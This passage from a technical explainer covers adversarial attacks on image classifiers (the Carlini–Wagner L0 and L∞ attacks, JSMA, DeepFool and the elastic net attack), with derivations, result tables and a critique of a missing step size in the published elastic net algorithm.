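Here gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with pixel i, and δᵢ is the change in that pixel, so their product estimates how much the pixel contributes to the fall in the loss. In the two-pixel example, the L2 solution is (0.3, 0.1) and the gradient is (−3, −1), so the products are −0.9 and −0.1. The attack freezes the second pixel, and the next L2 run returns (1/3, 0), which changes only one pixel, the fewest possible under L0. Carlini and Wagner also tried freezing the pixel that had changed least, but that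 rule left 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

Their printed rule picks the pixel with the smallest gᵢ·δᵢ, without taking absolute values. This product is negative for useful pixels, so following the rule literally would freeze the most useful pixel. Carlini (2016) takes absolute values in *l0_attack.py*.

With κ = 0, the margin loss is flat once the label has changed, so the gradient g has to come from a point just short of the boundary or from the loss without its cut-off. Carlini's code uses the gradient of the whole objective, including the distance term, at the first successful point. The margin term is normally flat by then, so the code appears to rank pixels mainly by how much each has changed, much like the simpler rule that did worse.

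The code can also freeze several pixels per round while many still differ from the original image. The limit is about 0.3 times the square root of the number of changed pixels, so it is nine per round when all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit differ and one when 11 or fewer do.

Each round needs its own penalty constant c. The attack starts with a very low value, such as 10⁻⁴, and doubles it after every failure. Unlike the L2 attack, it doesn't then bisect, presumably because a round only has to produce a successful change and a ranking of the pixels, not the shortest possible change. The code carries the successful c over to the next round. The last round can take the most computation, because the attack stops only when c has passed a ceiling. With the code's settings, that round can try 31 values of c, with 1,000 steps for each.

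Starting each round from the previous solution, known as a warm start, saves much of this work. Freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution only a little, so the optimiser needs fewer steps.

The attack never unfreezes a pixel, and Carlini and Wagner note that the final set may not be the smallest possible. In a variation on the two-pixel example, suppose the first pixel starts at 0.7 and the second at 0, so that they can rise by at most 0.3 and 1. The L2 solution is still (0.3, 0.1), and the attack again freezes the second pixel. But changing the first pixel alone can now raise 3δ₁ + δ₂ only to 0.9, so the next round fails and the attack returns two changed pixels. Changing only the second pixel, by 1, would have been enough.

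### How the saliency-map attack differs

The main earlier L0 attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), works in the opposite direction. It starts with no changed pixels and adds them in pairs. For each pair (p, q) it computes two sums of slopes:

α = ∂Zₜ/∂xₚ + ∂Zₜ/∂x_q
β = the same sum for every class other than t, added together

Increasing both pixels in a pair changes the target's logit at rate α and the sum of the other logits at rate β. Among the pairs with α above 0 and β below 0, JSMA picks the one with the largest −αβ and sets both pixels to an extreme value. It repeats this until the network outputs the target label or the number of changed pixels exceeds a limit.

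This version is called JSMA-Z. A variant, JSMA-F, uses probabilities instead of logits. Probabilities add up to 1, so β equals −α, and the rule reduces to choosing the pair that raises the target's probability fastest.

JSMA-Z gives equal weight to all classes other than the target, even those with no chance of being predicted. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. JSMA-Z would not change that pixel, although the least likely class's logit may be far too low for the increase to affect the prediction.

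Growing the set of pixels to change also requires a harder prediction than shrinking it. JSMA uses the current gradient to predict the effect of a large change to a pixel, whereas the L0 attack estimates the contribution of a pixel that has already been changed. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares both kinds of estimate with the true effects of adding and removing pixels. On five ImageNet networks, the rank correlation was 0.43 to 0.65 for removals, scored by gradient times change, and 0.06 to 0.12 for additions. These results favour shrinking the set, but the advantage may not be general, because the correlation for removals was at most 0.25 on seven of twelve CIFAR-10 networks.

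### The L∞ attack

The L∞ distance does have a slope, but only in the coordinate with the largest change. Suppose an attacker minimises c·f(x+δ) + ‖δ‖∞ when one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499. The distance term penalises only the first change, so the second can grow. After the next step the second change may be larger, and then the term penalises only that one. Carlini and Wagner found that the search can keep alternating between the two pixels while making almost no progress.

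They therefore penalise every change that exceeds a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x+δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1, where the penalty is 0 for every valid image. If a run produces the target label with every change below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again from that solution. Otherwise it stops and keeps the last successful solution. The attack searches for c by doubling it, as in the L0 attack.

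The printed formula uses δᵢ instead of |δᵢ|, so it would not penalize darkening a pixel. *attack_cw.py*, a separate implementation of the attack, includes the absolute value. Before multiplying τ by 0.9, it also lowers τ to the largest change reached, which saves rounds.

In the two-pixel example, the attack still succeeds after 13 reductions, when τ is 0.254. At the next threshold, 0.229, changing both pixels by the full τ raises 3δ₁ + δ₂ to only 0.915, so the attack stops. It returns a largest change of at most 0.254, close to the true minimum of 0.25. Because τ falls in steps of 10%, even an exact solver could return a change up to about 11% larger than necessary.

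Some software uses the same name for a different algorithm. The "Carlini & Wagner L∞" attack in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) takes a fixed budget ε, uses a change of variables to keep the change to each pixel within it, and searches for any adversarial example that meets this limit. This difference matters for later rankings because Cinà and colleagues place the L∞ attack among the five weakest on CIFAR-10 using implementations from this toolbox and one other library.

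### Results on undefended networks in 2017

In their 2017 comparison, Carlini and Wagner ran the L0 and L∞ attacks on the same undefended networks as the L2 attack. For the gradient sign methods, they searched for the smallest ε that worked. They counted any change that produced the target label as a success, however large.

The table gives the mean number of changed pixels for the L0 attacks and the mean largest change for the L∞ attacks. Success rates below 100% are in brackets, and the means include only successful attacks.

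| Dataset and target | L0 attack | JSMA-Z | JSMA-F | L∞ attack | Iterated gradient sign | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 8.5 | 20 | 17 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| MNIST, random | 16 | 56 | 45 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.26 (42%) |
| MNIST, hardest | 33 | 180 (98%) | 100 | 0.23 | 0.26 | – (0%) |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 5.9 | 20 | 25 | 0.0092 | 0.0078 | 0.015 (99%) |
| CIFAR-10, random | 13 | 58 | 110 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.029 (51%) |
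| CIFAR-10, hardest | 24 | 150 | 240 | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.34 (1%) |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 48 | – (0%) | – (0%) | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, random | 410 | – (0%) | – (0%) | 0.006 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| ImageNet, hardest | 5,200 | – (0%) | – (0%) | 0.01 | 0.03 (98%) | – (0%) |

The L0 attack needed to change between a sixth and a half as many pixels as the better version of JSMA. JSMA could not run on ImageNet, because comparing every pair among 268,000 pixel values takes about 2³⁶ operations per step. The L0 attack always reached its target on ImageNet. For random targets, it changed 410 pixels on average, less than 0.5% of the photograph, compared with 2% of an MNIST digit. The changes are visible on MNIST because a few pixels have to change a lot.

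JSMA's larger changes sometimes resembled the target digit. In an earlier experiment that started from an all-black image, JSMA produced recognisable digits for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with all three of their attacks, and none of the resulting images looked like the digit the network classified it as.

The L2 attack also clearly beat DeepFool, whose changes were on average 1.6 to 5 times as long, depending on the dataset. With more than two classes, DeepFool chooses which boundary to aim for at each step. It estimates the distance to each other class by dividing the gap between that class's logit and the original class's logit by the length of the gap's gradient, then steps towards the nearest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then lengthen the total change by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. They describe the method as greedy, with no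 guarantee of finding the smallest change. Unlike the L2 attack, DeepFool has no distance term to pull the image back towards the original once it is misclassified, which may partly explain why its changes are longer.

The gain in L∞ was much smaller. The iterated gradient sign method also succeeded every time on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in five of the six comparisons its changes were only 8 to 21% larger than those of the L∞ attack. In the sixth, the easiest CIFAR-10 target, its change was smaller (0.0078 against 0.0092, a difference of about a third of a grey level), although Carlini and Wagner say in their abstract that their attacks are "never worse". Several of these gaps are no larger than the 10% steps in which τ falls, so smaller steps might have changed them. The L∞ attack did more clearly better on ImageNet, where the iterated method needed changes three times as large for the hardest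 targets.

Carlini and Wagner report that on ImageNet they could obtain any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value. Their averages support this for untargeted attacks, where the L∞ attack's largest change averaged 0.004, or about one grey level, the smallest change an 8-bit image allows. Both gradient sign methods had the same average. For chosen labels, the L∞ attack averaged 0.006 for random targets and 0.01 for the hardest, or about 1.5 and 2.5 levels, so one level was not always enough.

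### The cost in time

Carlini and Wagner reported that their L∞ attack, like their L2 attack, was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, but only about 10 times slower than the iterated gradient sign method. Their L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than JSMA, which they had made 50 times faster before the comparison. They gave no exact times because they had written only some of the attacks to process many images at once.

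Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) published running times for 100 images per dataset in *Feature Squeezing*. They set the attacks to produce high-confidence adversarial examples, which probably made the searches longer. For the targeted attacks in the table, the target is the class after the correct one. The iterated gradient sign method is untargeted.

| Seconds per image | L0 attack | JSMA | L2 attack | L∞ attack | Iterated gradient sign |
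|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 68.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 51.2 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 367 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 225 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet | 608 | – | 20.6 | 211 | 0.2 |

The L∞ attack took more than 1,000 times as long as the iterated method on every dataset, partly because the iterated method had the easier task of causing any wrong label. The L0 attack took 44 to 86 times as long as JSMA. On MNIST, both attacks changed 4.7% of the pixels on average, but JSMA succeeded on only 71% of the images, while the L0 attack succeeded on all of them.

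Carlini and Wagner described the L0 attack as about as fast as a single-start L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, thanks to its warm starts. Xu and colleagues measured it as about 230 times slower on MNIST and 35 times slower on CIFAR-10, at least partly because the L2 code attacks many images in parallel. On ImageNet, with the least likely label as the target, the L0 attack took 979 seconds (about 16 minutes) per photograph.

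## The elastic net attack

The elastic net attack favours changing few pixels by adding an L1 penalty to the objective of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack. It does this in a single search, whereas the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack needs many runs of the L2 attack to confine a change to a few pixels. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) proposed the elastic net attack in *EAD*, short for "elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks".

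### The objective

The attack solves:

minimise c · f(x+δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖²
subject to x+δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

Here f is the same margin loss as before, and the attack searches for c in the same way. The new term is β times the L1 distance. When β = 0, the problem reduces to the Carlini–Wagner L2 problem.

The sum β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖² is called the elastic net penalty. Statisticians use it in regression to pick a small set of useful variables from many. The L1 part alone gives the lasso, and the squared L2 part alone gives ridge regression.

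The L0 distance has no useful gradient for gradient descent, so L1 is the usual substitute. L1 is convex and decreases steadily as a changed pixel moves back towards its original value.

The squared L2 term is still useful because the L1 distance does not distinguish between ways of dividing a change among pixels with equal influence. Suppose two such pixels must change by 0.4 in total. Changing one by 0.4 and changing both by 0.2 give the same L1 distance, but the squared L2 distance is 0.16 for the first and 0.08 for the second, so the elastic net penalty is lower when the pixels share the change. In regression, the same property lets the elastic net keep a group of closely correlated variables together.

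### Why an L1 penalty leaves pixels exactly unchanged

Suppose c·f falls by a for each unit of change in one pixel. When the pixel has changed by δ, the squared distance grows at rate 2δ, which is zero at δ = 0. Any positive a, however small, therefore moves the pixel a little, and the two rates balance at δ = a/2. This is why the L2 attack usually changes nearly every pixel that has any influence on f.

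The L1 penalty grows at rate β as soon as a pixel starts to change. If the push a is weaker than β, the pixel stays the same. If it is stronger, the pixel changes by (a − β)/2. With β = 0.1, pushes of 0.6, 0.12 and 0.04 give changes of 0.25, 0.01 and 0. Without the L1 penalty, they would give 0.3, 0.06 and 0.02.

In the two-pixel example, where the label changes once 3δ₁ + δ₂ reaches 1, the first pixel has three times the influence of the second. At the smallest successful change, the resistance on the first pixel must therefore be three times the resistance on the second:

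β + 2δ₁ = 3(β + 2δ₂)

Together with 3δ₁ + δ₂ = 1, this gives

δ = ( (3+β)/10, (1−3β)/10 )

The change to the second pixel reaches zero at β = 1/3. For larger β the solution stays at (1/3, 0), which is also the change with the smallest L1 norm.

| β | Smallest change | L1 | L2 | Smallest c that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.30, 0.10) | 0.400 | 0.316 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | (0.31, 0.07) | 0.380 | 0.318 | 0.240 |
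| 0.2 | (0.32, 0.04) | 0.360 | 0.322 | 0.280 |
| 1/3 | (0.333, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The last column rises because the loss term must now outweigh two penalties. The search for c adjusts for this automatically.

### Deriving the shrinkage-thresholding step

Plain gradient descent handles the L1 penalty badly. The slope of β|δᵢ| is β when δᵢ is positive and −β when it is negative, however close the pixel is to its original value. As a result, a δᵢ that should settle at zero repeatedly overshoots it, staying nearby but rarely reaching exactly zero.

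The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, avoids this by treating the two parts of the objective differently. Let g stand for the part without the L1 penalty:

g(δ) = c · f(x+δ) + ‖δ‖²

An ordinary gradient step with step size α moves δ to u = δ − α∇g(δ). This u also minimises the sum of the linear approximation to g at δ and a penalty on long steps, equal to the squared length of the step divided by 2α.

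As Beck and Teboulle (2009) explain in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, ISTA puts the L1 penalty into this small problem as it stands, without approximating it. After some rearranging, the new change v is the solution of:

minimise ‖v − u‖²/(2α) + β‖v‖₁
subject to x+v ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

This is called a proximal problem, because its first term keeps v close to u. Both terms are sums over pixels, so each pixel can be solved separately. For positive vᵢ, the slope of the objective is (vᵢ − uᵢ)/α + β, which is zero at vᵢ = uᵢ − αβ. That value is positive only if uᵢ is greater than αβ. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative values, and in between the minimum is at zero:

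- If uᵢ > αβ, then vᵢ = uᵢ − αβ.
- If uᵢ lies between −αβ and αβ, then vᵢ = 0.
- If uᵢ < −αβ, then vᵢ = uᵢ + αβ.

So the step shrinks every large change by αβ and sets every small one to exactly zero.

After thresholding, the attack enforces the box constraint by clipping each pixel to between 0 and 1. This gives the exact solution because the objective for a single pixel is convex, so if its minimum lies outside the valid range, the best valid value is the nearest end of the range. A pixel that returns to its original value is always valid. The attack therefore does not need the tanh change of variables, which would be hard to combine with thresholding. In terms of the variable w, the L1 penalty contains a tanh, and the simple thresholding rule no longer applies.

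Suppose a step in the two-pixel example starts from the change (0.2, 0.01), with c = 0.4, β = 0.5 and α = 0.1. Then 3δ₁ + δ₂ is 0.61, so the label has not changed yet and the margin loss still contributes to the gradient.

1. The gradient of g is (−3c + 2δ₁, −c + 2δ₂), or (−0.8, −0.38).
2. The gradient step adds 0.08 and 0.038, giving u = (0.28, 0.048).
3. The threshold αβ is 0.05. The first pixel shrinks to 0.23, and the second falls below the threshold and returns to 0.

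The new change is (0.23, 0). Further steps move the first pixel to the boundary at 1/3. The second pixel does not change, because its push of 0.4 is weaker than β.

### The full algorithm

ISTA is simple but slow. Beck and Teboulle prove that, on the problems their theory covers, the gap between the objective after k steps and its minimum shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by k. Their faster version, FISTA, improves this bound to a constant divided by k², with almost no extra computation per step. When they used both methods to remove blur from a photograph, FISTA reached a lower objective after 100 steps than ISTA did after 1,000.

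FISTA gets its speed from momentum: it takes the gradient a little further along the direction of the last move, instead of at the current point. Chen and colleagues add a fraction k/(k+3) of the last move, where k is the step number counted from 0. The fraction is 0 at the start, 0.25 at the next step, and 0.97 by step 100.

```
input: image x, target label t, confidence κ, L1 weight β

c    = 0.001
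best = none

repeat 9 times:
    δ = 0;  y = 0
    for k = 0 to 999:
        α     = step size, starting at 0.01 and decaying
        u     = y − α · (gradient of g at y)
        δ_new = shrink, threshold and clip u
        y     = δ_new + k/(k+3) · (δ_new − δ)
        δ     = δ_new
        if the attack succeeds at x + δ, and δ beats best
           under the decision rule:  best = δ
    raise or lower c, as in the L2 attack

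return x + best
```

Each gradient step starts from the extrapolated point y, which can fall outside the valid range. The attack chooses its final answer only from points that have been through the clipping step, so it never returns y itself.

Chen and colleagues say that FISTA gives the attack the optimal convergence rate for methods of its kind, but the proof of that rate does not apply here. It requires g to be convex, which a neural network's margin loss is not, and it requires the gradient of g to change gradually. The second condition fails even in the convex two-pixel example, because the gradient jumps by c·(3, 1) where the label changes. FISTA may well be fast on real networks, but that has to be shown by experiment.

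IBM's repository for the attack, *EAD*, builds on the code for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. To save time, it suggests fixing c at a large value instead of searching for it, although a large c made the L2 attack's changes to the input larger.

### Two rules for choosing the final example

Each run produces many successful adversarial images, and the attack must return one. Chen and colleagues consider two rules for choosing it. The elastic net rule selects the image with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖², and the L1 rule selects the one with the smallest ‖δ‖₁.

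The elastic net and L1 rules can select different images from the same run. A run on the two-pixel example with β = 0.1 might visit both (0.3, 0.1) and (1/3, 0). Their elastic net distortions are 0.140 and 0.144, so the elastic net rule returns the first. Their L1 distances are 0.400 and 0.333, so the L1 rule returns the second. The elastic net rule would return the second only if β were above 1/6.

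### A missing step size in the published algorithm

The derivation above gives a threshold of αβ, the step size times the L1 weight. Beck and Teboulle have the same threshold, but *EAD* uses β alone. The proof in the paper's supplement states the proximal problem without the step size, as ‖v − u‖²/2 + β‖v‖₁, and then applies the solution after a gradient step of size α. That is correct only if α is 1, and Chen and colleagues start with α = 0.01. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2018 also uses β.

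To see what this does, suppose the published step has settled, so that it leaves the change as it is. For a pixel with a positive change, the gradient step must then add exactly what the threshold takes away:

−α · (slope of g at that pixel) = β

So the slope of g at such a pixel is −β/α. At a minimum of g plus an L1 penalty, that slope equals minus the L1 weight. The published step therefore solves a problem with an L1 weight of β/α instead of β. With α = 0.01, the weight is 100β.

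The effective weight also grows throughout the run, because the step size α decays while the threshold stays at β. With the correct threshold, αβ, the decay would not change the solution, since the threshold would shrink along with the gradient step.

Two later PyTorch implementations, *ead.py* (Araujo, 2019) and the one in the torchattacks collection, threshold at β and multiply the initial step size by the square root of the fraction of the run that remains. The effective L1 weight therefore grows as the step size shrinks. It starts at 100β, doubles to 200β by three quarters of the way through the run, and reaches about 3,200β on the last of 1,000 steps.

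In the two-pixel example, the objective as stated with β = 0.01 has its minimum at (0.301, 0.097), very close to the L2 solution. With an L1 weight of 100β = 1, well above the value at which the minimum leaves the second pixel unchanged, the minimum is (1/3, 0). In the worked step above, which uses a larger step size of 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.05 would have returned both pixels to their original values.

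This error is easy to miss because the search for c compensates for it. Under the published step, a pixel can leave its original value only if the gradient of the loss with respect to that pixel exceeds β/α in magnitude. When c is too small for that, the attack fails, and the search multiplies c by 10 and reruns the attack, so the success rate stays near 100%.

Chen and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, so the claim that it affected their experiments is an inference. Their own results support it strongly. An attack that really minimised the stated objective at β = 0.01 would score at least as well on that objective as an attack run with β = 0. Here are the approximate scores for the easiest target labels on MNIST, computed from the mean distances in the paper:

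| Run | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Score with L1 weight 0.01 | Score with L1 weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net attack, β = 0 | 14.04 | 1.369 | 2.01 | 15.9 |
| Elastic net attack, β = 0.01 | 7.27 | 1.718 | 3.02 | 10.2 |
| Tanh and Adam, β = 0.01 | 12.98 | 1.380 | 2.03 | 14.9 |

On the stated objective, the elastic net attack with β = 0.01 did 50% worse than the same attack with no L1 penalty. With an L1 weight 100 times as large, it did by far the best of the three. The scores are approximate because they use the square of the mean length instead of the mean squared length, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

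The same pattern holds on ImageNet. At β = 0.001, the stated objective is about 2.5 for the elastic net attack and 0.7 for the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, which has no L1 penalty. At β = 0.1, the values are 9.4 and 23.7, respectively.

The adversarial examples are still valid, because the network does misclassify them and their distances are measured directly. The mistake is in what β means. Correcting the threshold while keeping β = 0.001 gives something close to the plain L2 attack, because at that weight the L1 term makes up less than 1% of the penalty on MNIST. Getting results like the published ones would take a β at least 100 times as large.

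### Whether tanh really fails with an L1 penalty

The discrepancy also undermines the paper's argument for dropping the change of variables. Chen and colleagues optimized the elastic net objective both with their own algorithm and with Carlini and Wagner's tanh change of variables and Adam, at values of β from 0 to 0.01. Their algorithm's L1 distance fell sharply as β rose, while the other method's barely changed on MNIST. They concluded that the tanh method is "insensitive" to β and unsuited to the problem.

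But Adam used the L1 penalty at its stated weight β, while the thresholding step applied at least 100 times that weight. A fairer comparison pairs the tanh version at a given β with the elastic net attack at β/100. The table does this for the easiest target labels, with the mean L1 and L2 distances in each cell.

| L1 weight at the start | Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tanh, β = 0 | 13.93 / 1.377 | 7.17 / 0.209 |
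| 0 | Elastic net attack, β = 0 | 14.04 / 1.369 | 6.64 / 0.201 |
| 0.001 | Tanh, β = 10⁻³ | 13.80 / 1.377 | 6.96 / 0.211 |
| 0.001 | Elastic net attack, β = 10⁻⁵ | 13.66 / 1.369 | 5.97 / 0.201 |
| 0.01 | Tanh, β = 10⁻² | 12.98 / 1.380 | 5.96 / 0.222 |
| 0.01 | Elastic net attack, β = 10⁻⁴ | 12.79 / 1.372 | 4.64 / 0.215 |
| 0.1 | Elastic net attack, β = 10⁻³ | 9.81 / 1.427 | 4.01 / 0.261 |
| 1 | Elastic net attack, β = 10⁻² | 7.27 / 1.718 | 3.69 / 0.357 |

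On MNIST, the two methods give nearly the same L1 distance when their weights match (12.98 and 12.79 at a weight of 0.01). Most of tanh's apparent insensitivity to the weight seems to come from testing it only at weights too small to matter. The large reductions in L1 distance appear at weights of 0.1 and 1, where the paper has no tanh results.

On CIFAR-10, however, the tanh method did respond to the L1 weight, even at the weights tested. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.01 lowered the L1 distance by 17% with tanh and by 30% with the elastic net attack, which uses thresholding instead. The hardest MNIST target labels showed the same pattern, with the L1 distance falling by 3% with tanh and 7% with thresholding.

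Part of that remaining advantage may come from the decaying step size, which pushes the effective weight above 100β as the run goes on. Part may also come from thresholding itself, which can return a pixel to exactly its original value, while Adam only brings it close. On an image with thousands of pixel values, these small differences add up. Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the failure of tanh, citing earlier work on how inefficiently gradient methods handle penalties with corners. Running tanh at weights of 0.1 and 1 would help separate the two explanations.

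The threshold has no effect in the rows with β = 0, so they compare the two optimisers directly on the L2 problem. FISTA with clipping found changes with slightly smaller L2 norms than Adam with tanh did. This fits with Carlini and Wagner's finding that projected descent did as well as the change of variables.

### How the results vary with β

Chen and colleagues ran the attack with both decision rules at values of β from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻². The table gives mean L1 and L2 distances for a randomly chosen target label. At β = 0, the mean distances were 22.63 (L1) and 1.95 (L2) on MNIST, and 13.39 and 0.39 on CIFAR-10.

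| β | L1 weight at the start | MNIST, elastic net rule | MNIST, L1 rule | CIFAR-10, elastic net rule | CIFAR-10, L1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 | 22.60 / 1.98 | 21.75 / 1.97 | 12.24 / 0.39 | 11.03 / 0.40 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 20.98 / 1.95 | 18.69 / 1.98 | 10.40 / 0.41 | 7.70 / 0.47 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 17.40 / 2.00 | 14.11 / 2.21 | 8.18 / 0.50 | 6.13 / 0.62 |
| 10⁻² | 1 | 13.56 / 2.40 | 11.69 / 2.68 | 8.11 / 0.74 | 5.28 / 0.96 |
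| 5 × 10⁻² | 5 | 13.38 / 2.71 | 11.59 / 2.87 | 7.74 / 1.08 | 6.57 / 1.23 |

As β rises, the L1 distance mostly falls and the L2 distance rises, as in the two-pixel example. The largest change to any single pixel also rises. On MNIST with the L1 rule, it goes from 0.53 at the smallest β to 0.99 at the largest, where the attack turns some pixels almost fully from black to white or white to black.

For the same β, the L1 rule always gives a smaller L1 distance than the elastic net rule, often by a quarter or more on CIFAR-10. The elastic net rule scores images using the stated β, which is much smaller than the weight the thresholding step applies. At β = 0.001, the L1 term hardly affects which image the rule picks, so it returns a successful image with close to the smallest L2 distance. In practice, the thresholding step generates sparse candidates, and the elastic net rule picks one of the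 less sparse ones.

At the largest values of β, the L1 distance sometimes goes back up. With the L1 rule on CIFAR-10, it rises from 5.28 to 6.57 between the last two rows, and from 8.44 to 12.81 for the hardest labels. This could not happen with an exact minimiser, because giving L1 more weight can never make a solution with a larger L1 distance preferable. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to "excessive shrinking and thresholding", and the unscaled threshold would explain why it is excessive. At β = 0.05, the search is coarse because a pixel leaves its original value only if a single gradient step moves it by more than 0.05, or about 13 grey levels.

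They chose β = 0.001 for the rest of their experiments. This value reduced the L1 distance considerably on both datasets, and they judged the L2 and L∞ distances still comparable to those at β = 0.

### Comparison with other attacks on undefended networks

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's network designs and 1,000 correctly classified test images from each dataset. For ImageNet, they used Inception v3, with 100 images and nine wrong labels. The elastic net attack and the L2 attack each tried nine values of c, with 1,000 steps per value, a tenth as many as Carlini and Wagner used.

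They also tested L1, L2 and L∞ versions of the fast gradient method and its iterated form. For each image, they tried 1,000 perturbation sizes and kept the smallest that worked. The iterated versions used 10,000 gradient computations per image, compared with 9,000 for the elastic net attack.

The single-step methods reached a random target class on 35 to 52% of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and on at most 3% of ImageNet images. The table gives the mean L1, L2 and L∞ distances for the stronger attacks, which always succeeded except for the iterated L1 method on ImageNet, which succeeded 77% of the time.

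| Random target | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 22.46 / 1.97 / 0.51 | 13.62 / 0.39 / 0.044 | 232.2 / 0.71 / 0.03 |
| Iterated gradient, L1 | 32.94 / 2.61 / 0.59 | 17.53 / 0.50 / 0.055 | 526.4 / 1.61 / 0.054 |
| Iterated gradient, L2 | 30.32 / 2.41 / 0.56 | 17.12 / 0.49 / 0.054 | 774.1 / 2.36 / 0.086 |
| Iterated gradient, L∞ | 71.39 / 3.47 / 0.23 | 33.30 / 0.68 / 0.018 | 864.2 / 2.08 / 0.01 |
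| Elastic net, elastic net rule | 17.40 / 2.00 / 0.59 | 8.18 / 0.50 / 0.097 | 69.5 / 1.56 / 0.24 |
| Elastic net, L1 rule | 14.11 / 2.21 / 0.77 | 6.07 / 0.61 / 0.17 | 40.9 / 1.60 / 0.29 |

The elastic net attack has the smallest L1 distances on every dataset, the Carlini–Wagner attack the smallest L2 distances, and the iterated L∞ method the smallest L∞ distances. How much the elastic net attack increases L2 relative to the Carlini–Wagner attack depends on the dataset. On MNIST, the elastic net rule lowers L1 by 23% and raises L2 by less than 2%. On ImageNet, it lowers L1 by 70%, from 232.2 to 69.5, but more than doubles L2, from 0.71 to 1.56. The L1 rule lowers L1 further, to 40.9, with almost no additional increase in L2.

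The size of the advantage also depends on the target label. For the easiest ImageNet labels, the L1 rule's changes had an L1 distance of 22, against 157 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. For the hardest labels, the distances were 100 and 330.

Chen and colleagues highlight the comparison with the iterated L1 method, where the elastic net rule reduces the L1 distance by 47% on MNIST, 53% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on ImageNet. This comparison makes the attack look better than it should, because the iterated L1 method uses the L1 norm only to set the length of each step. It moves along the gradient, so it changes every pixel that has any influence. In the two-pixel example, it would move along (3, 1) and reach the boundary at (0.3, 0.1), the L2 solution, while an efficient L1 step would change only the most influential pixel. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the iterated L1 method even had slightly larger L1 distances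 than the iterated L2 method. The Carlini–Wagner attack is the stronger baseline, and the reductions against it are 23%, 40% and 70%.

### How sparse the changes are

The paper's tables do not give the number of changed pixels, but the other distances allow a rough estimate. If a change alters m pixel values by the same amount, its L1 distance divided by its L2 distance is √m. If the amounts are unequal, the true number is larger than this estimate. Applied to the mean distances, the ratio gives:

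| Estimated minimum number of changed values | MNIST (of 784) | CIFAR-10 (of 3,072) | ImageNet (of 268,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 130 | 1,200 | 108,000 |
| Elastic net, elastic net rule | 76 | 270 | 2,000 |
| Elastic net, L1 rule | 41 | 98 | 660 |

On ImageNet, the L1 penalty concentrates a change that was spread over much of the photograph into roughly a hundredth as many values. The result is still less sparse than that of Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack on small images. For random targets, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 pixels (at most 39 values) on CIFAR-10.

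Concentrating the change in fewer pixels makes those pixels change more. On ImageNet with the L1 rule, the largest change to a pixel in each image averages 0.293, or about 75 grey levels, compared with about 8 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Based on selected examples, Chen and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images as visually indistinguishable from the originals. They did not test this with human viewers, and a pixel 75 levels off could show up as a speck in a smooth area such as the sky.

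They also argue that L2 and L∞ are insufficient for judging robustness, because the attack always succeeds despite its large L2 and L∞ distances. But success at a larger distance doesn't count against a measure, since a larger change should make the attack easier. The L1 results are better evidence. Someone who had only the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack would estimate that reaching a random target on ImageNet requires an L1 distance of about 232, but the elastic net attack reached such targets at 41.

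## Defensive distillation tested with both attacks

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defensive distillation, which required little more than training the network a second time. The defence had reportedly cut the success rate of an earlier attack on MNIST from about 95% to 0.5%. Chen and colleagues later ran the elastic net attack on the same defence.

### The defence in four steps

Distillation began as a way to compress networks: a small network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by giving both networks the same architecture. Their method uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit z before the exponential:

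pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(zₙ/T))

T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax. At T = 100, logits of 5, 3 and 1 become almost equal probabilities: 0.340, 0.333 and 0.327. The defence works as follows:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at T, and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again at T.
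4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

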